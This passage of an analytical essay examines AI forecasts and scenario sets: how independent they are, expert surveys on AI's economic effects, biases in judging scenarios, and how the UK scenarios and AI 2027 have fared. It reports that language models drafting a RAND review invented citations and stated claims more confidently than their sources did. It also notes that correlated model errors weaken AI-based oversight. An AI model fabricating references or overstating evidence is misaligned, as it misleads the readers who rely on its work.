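Sarma and colleagues support their claim with an "independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND itself published that assessment. Two of its authors, Daan Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, also wrote CFG's scenarios, and a third, Maksym Andriushchenko, belonged to the Safety Report team that advised the OECD. RAND says the assessment reviewed "the same evidence". It may be good work, but it adds very little as a separate source.

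Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that large investments in AI are an independent check on forecasts, even though companies lose money if they are wrong. The biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest forecasts, and some may spend heavily only because they fear falling behind a rival.

Forecasts can also come true because many people share them. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. If forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, they may bring AGI closer. The forecasters would then deserve some credit for accuracy, but their earlier agreement would still not have been independent evidence.

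A better test would compare when and why each method's estimates changed. If chip prices changed the compute-based estimates in a month with few model releases, and survey responses from people who hadn't seen those estimates later shifted the same way, the case that the two methods provide separate evidence would be much stronger. Until someone does this, the safest reading of RAND's claim is that several communities found recent progress faster than they had expected.

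### When language models write the drafts

Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of RAND's review. The lead researcher supplied outlines, and the models produced drafts from what they had learned in training. The human team then checked the drafts, added recent publications and revised the text over dozens of rounds. Each co-author also checked every reference.

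The team found invented citations, outdated facts and claims that the models stated more confidently than the original sources did. It saw no sign that these errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but it watched for blind spots the models might share. Checking references helps catch invented citations but does much less to reveal a relevant study or objection that none of the models mentioned.

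Using models from three companies protects against errors only to the extent that the models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared errors in more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

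Suppose an editor investigates two models' answers only where they differ, and both models are wrong on 20 questions. If their errors were random, the wrong answers would match on about seven questions, and the editor would miss those mistakes. At the measured rate of agreement, the editor would miss 12. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so picking the best model from each company is a poor way to get independent errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

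These measurements come from tasks with known answers. The rate may be different for forecasts about AI, but matching errors would be harder to notice in long-range forecasts because there are no known answers to check them against. The models have probably also learned from much of the same online writing about AGI, including the forecasts they later help to review.

Using similar AI models can make scenario sets less independent in ways that acknowledgements and reference lists can't fully reveal. Two institutions could have no advisers in common and never read each other's work, yet ask similar models to list the main uncertainties about AI and receive similar lists. RAND disclosed which models it used and for what, so readers can at least consider this possibility. Teams could reduce the risk by drawing up their own list of uncertainties before consulting a model, because a factor missing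 from that list is unlikely to appear in any of the scenarios.

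## Surveys and experiments on how people judge scenarios

Experts help to choose the uncertainties in a scenario set, vote on combinations and comment on drafts, but the finished set rarely records how likely each expert thought each future was. Some surveys do collect these estimates. Psychologists have also tested how working through scenarios or hearing other people's views affects people's judgement.

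### What five groups expect from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a long survey on AI and the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. Most of its results group the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

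The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend that long on the survey.

Respondents read three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

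- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI handles almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home.

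AI counts as having a capability only if it performs as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how many firms use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

The table gives each group's median answers in percent. In the last four columns, the first number is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast if progress is rapid. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

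| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Yearly growth 2025–29 | Yearly growth 2045–49 | Participation 2030 | Participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38 | 50 | 10 | 2.5 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 61 / 59 | 58 / 55 |
| AI experts | 30 | 50 | 15 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 61 / 60 | 60 / 54 |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 46 | 10 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 62 / 59 | 58 / 55 |
| Public | 30 | 45 | 19 | 2.4 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 4.5 | 62 / 61 | 60 / 58 |

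Economists on average gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet the median economist expected growth of 2.5%, barely above the recent 2.4%. In their written reasons, economists often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their median forecast is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

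All the groups' overall growth forecasts for 2025–29 fall between 2.4% and 2.5%, but the groups differ more about what would happen if progress is rapid. In that case, AI experts expect 5.3% growth in the late 2040s and economists expect only 3.5%. Much of this difference doesn't show in the overall forecasts because every group thinks rapid progress is unlikely. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. This could also explain the agreement.

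Economists expect rapid AI progress to reduce labour force participation to 55% by 2050, compared with about 59% if progress is slow, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 5% overall and 6% with rapid progress, so they mostly expect displaced workers to leave the labour force. They are very uncertain, however, and pooling their individual ranges gives about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 if progress is rapid.

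Economists and the public differed only modestly in their overall forecasts for growth and participation, but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 14% of economists. Two institutions could likewise agree on a scenario and still recommend different responses.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 5% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects 3% and 2%. Their overall forecasts are

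Ana: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4%

Ben: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1%.

Most of Ben and Ana's disagreement is about economics. Ben's forecast would rise to 2.2% if he adopted only Ana's probability, but to 3.2% if he adopted only her view of the economic effects.

Karger and colleagues do a similar calculation with variances, and include each person's own uncertainty. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the total variance has four parts:

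| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the total, and nearly all of it is about the effects of a given level of AI. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how good AI will get.

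The result depends partly on how small these economists expect the effects to be. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a chance of between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by just over 0.1 points. If it added 12 points, the forecast would change by more than 1.5 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect an economic explosion, but this sample may include few of them.

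The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about how fast AI will progress as disagreement about its effects on growth. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Respondents may also have pictured different AI under the same label. Their written reasons suggest that those who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

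In February 2026 the institute gave a shortened version of the survey to a separate expert panel. The median economist on this panel put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0% if it happened, slightly less than the 3.3% in the main survey. The two panels differed considerably about AI progress but little about its effects, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of judgment.

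The usual division of scenarios into slow, steady and fast progress may therefore leave out most of what economists disagree about. A pair of scenarios like the UK's "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", which differ in job losses but not in capability, represents this disagreement better than another level of capability would.

### The survey beside the Anthropic model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give much larger numbers for their extreme scenario. This is the Anthropic Institute's calibrated model, and its results for January 2030 are:

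| Outcome | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above a world without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cognitive workers, those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up about 62% of the workforce. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five of them is unemployed.

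The model's 15.4% growth is for the last year before 2030, whereas the economists' 3.3% in the survey is an annual average over five years. The model's GDP figures imply average growth of about 8% a year over the same five years, so the different periods account for more than half of the gap between the two numbers.

The timing of the AI differs too. The survey's rapid scenario describes capabilities at the end of 2030, but its growth question stops at the beginning of that year, so respondents were forecasting growth in the period leading up to those capabilities. In the model, AI is already doing almost half of today's cognitive work by January 2030.

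The survey nevertheless assumes broader AI capabilities than the model does. Its rapid scenario includes robots that can do housework and the full range of factory tasks, while the model leaves out advances in robotics. In the model's extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks in the economy, or about 80% of cognitive work. If capability were the only difference, the survey should have produced the higher growth figure.

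The extreme scenario also fixes adoption at 60% of the tasks AI can affect, whereas survey respondents could expect much less. Korinek told Michigan Public (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026) that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. By the simple multiplication behind such models, cutting adoption from 60% to 20% would cut the extreme scenario's productivity gain from about 14% to 5%. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, Anthropic thinks the scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself and extraordinarily fast adoption.

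Adoption may explain less of the gap than this suggests. The median economist in the survey expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 if progress is rapid. In the model's extreme scenario, firms use AI for 30% of all tasks. The units differ, since a fully automated task takes up no working hours, but the numbers are not far apart. The scenario's assumptions about what AI does with those tasks may matter more. It assumes that AI performs 90% of them without a worker, more than doubles productivity on them and creates no new tasks for people.

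Some disagreement probably remains. Economists, pooled together, gave growth only a one in ten chance of exceeding 6.4% with rapid progress, and average growth of 8% is above that. The AI experts gave at least a one in ten chance to growth of 10% or more, so 8% is within their range. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also reports that the economist Ben Moll and a co-author doubt the most dramatic growth figures. The model's assumption about the supply of capital is based on Moll's own research.

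Neither source has much information about the 2030s, when the two views might differ most. The model stops in 2030, and the survey's next growth question covers 2045–49. Both sources would be consistent with an economy that grows very fast for several years while firms adopt AI and then returns to 3.5% growth.

The unemployment comparison needs a similar check, because the model assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, while the economists expect many to give up. Comparing unemployment rates alone therefore exaggerates the difference. The rate rises by eight points in the model's extreme scenario and by one point in the economists' answers. The gap in employment is still large, but much smaller. Employment falls by about five percentage points of the adult population in the extreme scenario, compared with a world without AI. The economists' median answers imply a fall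 of just under three points between slow and rapid progress.

The figure of one in five also depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the model, wages for cognitive work adjust gradually, with half of the remaining gap closing each year. Faster adjustment reduces unemployment but also lowers wages, so the unemployment figure alone is incomplete. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. With very slow adjustment, unemployment would be 24% and wages would be slightly higher than without AI.

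Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. They then put each person's answers into the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The lower quartile was 3% and the upper quartile was 19%.

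That result implies average growth of about 3.7% a year over 2025–29, while the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 2.4%. The Anthropic survey questioned different people months later, so opinion may have changed, but the method could also explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute showed people past growth rates and asked them for a future one, whereas Anthropic asked people about AI and used a model to calculate growth from their answers, with the model's remaining settings taken from the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions in the same way. Some of them will probably get a growth rate they would not have given if asked directly, and will have to decide whether to distrust the model or their first guess.

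The survey and the model also share some intellectual background, since Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, who helped write the institute's study, have written papers with Korinek. The two sets of results still differ, as one would expect when one comes from the beliefs of hundreds of respondents and the other from a model's equations.

### Months of debate, and a change of wording

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to resolve disagreements among forecasters through debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on catastrophic risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams where they had to explain their reasoning to each other.

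The superforecasters and AI experts barely moved towards each other. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Averaging the two medians would give a number that few people on either side believed.

A smaller project in 2023 looked for the cause. It paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, and after about eight weeks the groups' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were still around 20% and 0.1%. The organisers looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the groups closer together, but even the best of these would probably close only a small part of the gap. Both groups could therefore accept the same scenarios for 2030 and still disagree widely about what would follow.

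The wording of a question can change forecasts more than debate does. AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys ask some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and ask others the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be similar. In the 2016 survey, the medians were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, a gap of 77 years. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the gap was 69 years.

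Sarma and colleagues emphasised the 13-year shift in the median date for tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap due to wording is five times as large. The shift is still meaningful because the wording of the question about tasks stayed the same, but the size of the gap is a reason to trust changes in the answers more than the dates themselves. It also means that two surveys with different questions could agree by accident.

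How a question is asked also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its probability by a given year. The second format tended to produce later dates. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Another group, asked for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI, gave 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

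### Detailed stories feel more likely

The same error appears when experts read short scenarios. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a conference on forecasting. Half of them estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break. The analysts rated the less likely event more than three times as likely because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

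Scenario writers deliberately supply such reasons. Each cause that "Slow Burn" gives for its slowdown makes the story easier to believe, even though it adds another event that has to happen. A reviewer who finds the scenario convincing may be responding to the quality of the explanation.

Splitting a possibility into parts can also make people judge it more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminded people of causes they had overlooked or given too little weight.

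Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who also co-wrote the institute's 2026 study, found this effect in scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists and non-specialists about the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have become independent. Participants worked through detailed ways events could unfold and judged how likely each was. Exactly one of the possible futures had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to well over one.

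The open-minded participants, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were more likely than those who saw the world through one big idea to raise the probability of one future without lowering the others enough. They made this error when there were many stories because they took each one seriously, although they had been the better forecasters elsewhere in his research. A workshop that invites imaginative people and asks them to keep an open mind may therefore make this error worse.

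Asking for probabilities that add up to 100% would at least expose the problem. Suppose experts judge four scenarios separately and give them 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which total 130%. Scaling these down to about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19% makes them consistent, but they may still be wrong if one story was better written. When a workshop only asks whether each scenario is plausible, participants may not notice the excess, because any number of scenarios can be plausible.

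### Wider ranges and changed choices

Scenarios can also help correct the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, which are often too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked business students for such ranges before and after they worked with several scenarios. Their ranges generally widened, which suggests that the scenarios reminded them of outcomes they had ignored. He saw this as using one bias to counter another, because people's attraction to a good story helps them take unfamiliar outcomes seriously.

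Wider ranges are better only if the original ones were too narrow, and for AI in 2030 we can't tell whether they were until the outcomes are known. Schoemaker's students were also not specialists making decisions in their own field.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran field experiments in which transport experts judged long-term investments in freight infrastructure before and after using scenarios. The experts came to favour investments that would be useful in the scenario they had just worked with and turned against those that would not. They did not become consistently more or less confident in their judgments. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

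This is encouraging for officials who want policies that work in many futures, but it also means that whoever chooses the scenarios influences the decision. If staff at the UK health department responded like the transport experts, working only with the three scenarios with more capable AI would have made them keener on investments that pay off if AI becomes advanced, even if they had learned nothing about how likely that is.

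### Seeing what other experts think

In most workshops, participants hear each other's views before they give their final judgement. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) tested how this affects estimates. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how long Switzerland's border with Italy is and how many murders the country had in a year. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate and others saw no one else's estimates.

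The estimates moved closer together when students saw the others' answers, but the group did not become more accurate. The correct answer became more likely to lie towards the edge of the group's estimates or outside them. Students still grew more confident, presumably because they took the narrower spread as a sign that they were right. An outsider who saw only the final answers could easily mistake the agreement for accuracy too.

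Such influence can sometimes help. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that groups could become more accurate when each person saw the estimates of a few others and nobody was especially influential. People who were further from the truth tended to change their answers more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. A workshop with a famous expert is probably more like the centralised network.

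Even the institute's 2026 survey, which people completed separately, included some social information. The question about AI scenarios included forecasts from 361 experts in an earlier panel, who on average expected 29.8% of a future panel to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was almost identical, at 47.4%, but their average for rapid progress was only 14.0%, so they did not just copy the earlier panel. A version of the survey without those forecasts would show how much they affected the answers.

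The simplest protection is to collect estimates privately before any discussion and publish them alongside the final estimates. Convergence after someone presents a new fact is a good reason to take the final estimates seriously, but when experts converge after seeing only the average, their first estimates are better evidence of what each of them knew.

### What a verdict of "plausible" is worth

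People can agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence. "Plausible" is probably even less precise, since people can call a future plausible without meaning that it is likely.

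The verdict is still somewhat informative, because experts can reject a future. Suppose a panel would call 95% of the futures that come true plausible, but also 70% of those that don't. A verdict of "plausible" would then raise a future's probability from 5% to only 6.7%, while "implausible" would lower it to 0.9%. These rates are invented, but for any panel that accepts most of what it sees, a rejection will be much more informative than an acceptance.

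A panel's rejections, and its reasons for them, are therefore worth publishing. If the Government Office for Science had listed the pairs of outcomes that its 2023 team excluded, another team could check whether its own experts would also reject them. If both panels rejected a future, that would be better evidence than if both judged it plausible, provided they hadn't relied on the same advisers or the same argument.

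What the experts saw before they answered also matters. The experiments suggest that if they read a finished story, its causes and details made it more convincing than it should have been. Their answer is easier to interpret if they judged a short description with a clear boundary, such as "AI completes month-long software projects with 80% success by the end of 2030". The OECD's interviews were closer to using short descriptions, because the experts said what performance they expected.

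An expert workshop is worth holding because it can find contradictions, correct technical mistakes and suggest futures the writers had missed. But if readers learn only that the experts found a scenario plausible, they should raise their estimate of the scenario's probability very little, and they should not raise it again because experts at a second workshop found a similar scenario plausible.

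## AI scenarios checked against what happened

Most AI scenario sets describe 2030, but some institutions published theirs early enough for readers to compare the first years with events. Readers can test a set's coverage by checking whether events stay inside its range, but a set with a wide enough range always passes. Scoring measures how much probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so nobody can score a set without probabilities.

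Scoring penalises vagueness as well as error. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the result, where the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, steady and fast progress probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and progress turns out to be fast. The score is

(0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.78.

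Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each outcome a third would score 0.67, which is better.

That doesn't make the second person the better forecaster. Suppose 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 were exactly the right probabilities on the evidence available. The informed forecaster would still lose to equal thirds half the time, because they would win only if progress was steady. Their average score would be 0.62, against 0.67 for equal thirds, and distinguishing an advantage that small from luck would take about 115 independent questions. The year 2030 will have only one outcome, and questions about it won't be independent, because unexpectedly fast progress would affect many of the answers at once.

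### The UK scenarios from 2023

When GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, it said the leading models had only limited abilities in planning, reasoning, memory and mathematics. In its lowest scenario for 2030, "AI Disappoints", AI is somewhat better than in the early 2020s but has improved more slowly than many people expected.

AI passed that level years early. The Government Office for Science cites a 50% time horizon of about four minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, and by November the horizon was about a working week. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems. Even if that proof were flawed, "AI Disappoints" would no longer describe the leading systems.

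The set as a whole still passes, because its capability scale runs up to a self-improving artificial general intelligence, and AI in late 2026 is somewhere below that. GO-Science deserves some credit for setting the upper end so high, since a team that had expected only better chatbots would already have failed. But progress could hardly have gone past an upper end that high.

A test on a single variable is harder to pass. Each of the five 2023 scenarios scores either 1 or 5 for access to AI, meaning that either a few companies control it or almost anyone can get it. In 2026 a few companies lead, but open models are only months behind. None of the five scenarios describes that situation, probably because the team built them from pairs of extremes. Two scenarios in the 2026 rewrite score 3 for access.

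GO-Science could fairly reply that access might still move to one extreme by 2030. It could also fairly reply that it always expected a mixture of its scenarios, but if any mixture counts as covered, no outcome between the extremes could count as a failure.

### Could AI still stall at its 2025 level?

By February 2026, AI time horizons had already passed the four-hour software tasks that the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario describes for 2030. Newer evidence also suggests that progress has not stalled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

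Sources disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in an analysis Naam cites, attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Both explanations are incompatible with a stall that began in 2025.

The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate.

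The exact speed is much less certain than the direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's figure comes from well-specified tests, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for much more and better evidence. Naam finds that, on real research tasks at OpenAI, the task length agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

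The OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls is already wrong about software. Its description of software could be true in 2030 only if AI got worse or people stopped using the better systems. The scenario may still be right about robots, since the benchmarks that improved mostly test work on a computer.

Progress could also stall in 2027, at a higher level of capability. Governments should prepare for that, but it isn't the future the OECD described. An official who planned for the OECD's version would have expected AI to manage half a day of programming, not a week. If writers postpone the start of the stall every year, they will always have a stall scenario that events haven't ruled out, so a coverage test should use the original scenario.

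### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares its predictions with events up to early 2026. For each numerical prediction, the report estimates a pace of progress, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

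The leading company's valuation gives a rough example of how to compare the actual pace of events with the scenario's. In the scenario, the valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so by a simple count the actual pace was 2/6, or about a third, of the scenario's.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
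|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI | Rising from early 2025 | Behind |
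| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph published with the story contained an error. Actual progress was slightly faster than a central curve from the underlying model but a third slower than the published curve.

The AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the grades within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. The simple average of all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but the project made it after the results were in.

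The choice affects the dates. The story has AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between the summer of 2027 and the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

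Part of the shortfall came from a starting estimate that was too high. After *AI 2027* appeared, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. It thought the speed-up took until late 2025 to reach roughly the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

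The story's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. As predicted, agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users, while coding agents became much more independent. Some of the other correct statements were already true when the story came out, and the AI Futures Project calls one of these "an easy one". The story clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage, which it put at three to nine months. The AI Futures Project put the actual gap at two months at most.

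### Who does the grading

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but published the individual grades so that others could check them. Self-grading leaves a lot of room for judgement. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and warned readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Its success rate is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

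*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, assessed the scenario more favorably than its authors did. It found that events were about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August 2025 fulfilled by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken about six months, or 83% of the predicted pace. The review adds that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

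Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also finds that the story was right about the uneven success of agents. But its figure for the overall pace, about two-thirds, comes from the AI Futures Project's own grading, so it is not an independent measurement.

Naam, the harshest outside critic, calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The story's writers used METR-style software tasks and had warned that real work might differ, so Naam's result doesn't contradict a grade based on METR's benchmark. But it does suggest that the benchmark is a poor guide to the work that the story's later events depend on.

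The size of that gap is uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on internal company tasks only two or three times below the one on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at around 20 times METR's, though the author had expected a factor of four. A scenario's forecast of "task length" can therefore look too fast or too slow depending on which tasks a grader picks.

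### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

In November 2026, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up its own development by a factor of about 1.7, if METR's findings at Anthropic are right. That would put progress on this measure five months ahead of the scenario.

This figure covers one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the 65%. Most of the evidence behind it is still secret. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but METR's trial of programmers had shown how unreliable such impressions can be.

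Time horizons suggest a different conclusion. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project wrote that progress at the story's speed would bring an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as it was for GPT-5, it is about eight hours. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, closing the 15-fold gap to 120 hours would take another 14 months. Unreleased models may be closer, but the two measures seem unlikely to place AI at the same point in the story.

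AI Futures Project's own forecasts have changed direction too. They moved later during 2025, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all of its forecasters thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research sometime in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of the present acceleration had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

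None of these grades measures the accuracy of the authors' probabilities. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that they accepted a less likely story to include more detail. A forecaster who gave even odds that events would move faster or slower than that timeline could be well calibrated either way.

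### The story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI in a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Many people took *AI 2027* seriously because of that post. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, presents the post as a remarkable success with a few exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiation, three years earlier than he had expected. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear.

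The post is better evidence than a vague prediction because readers can find these mistakes. But people remember it because it did well. If 100 people each guessed at random on 20 yes-or-no questions about the future, on average two of them would get at least 15 right, and others would still be discussing those two people's predictions five years later.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement than his earlier post, since readers knew about it before anyone could tell how it would turn out. But it isn't independent of that post. If both rely on the same view of how AI improves, an error in that view might not show up until the late 2020s, after years in which the forecasts seemed accurate.

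### Forecasts for 2025 compared with results

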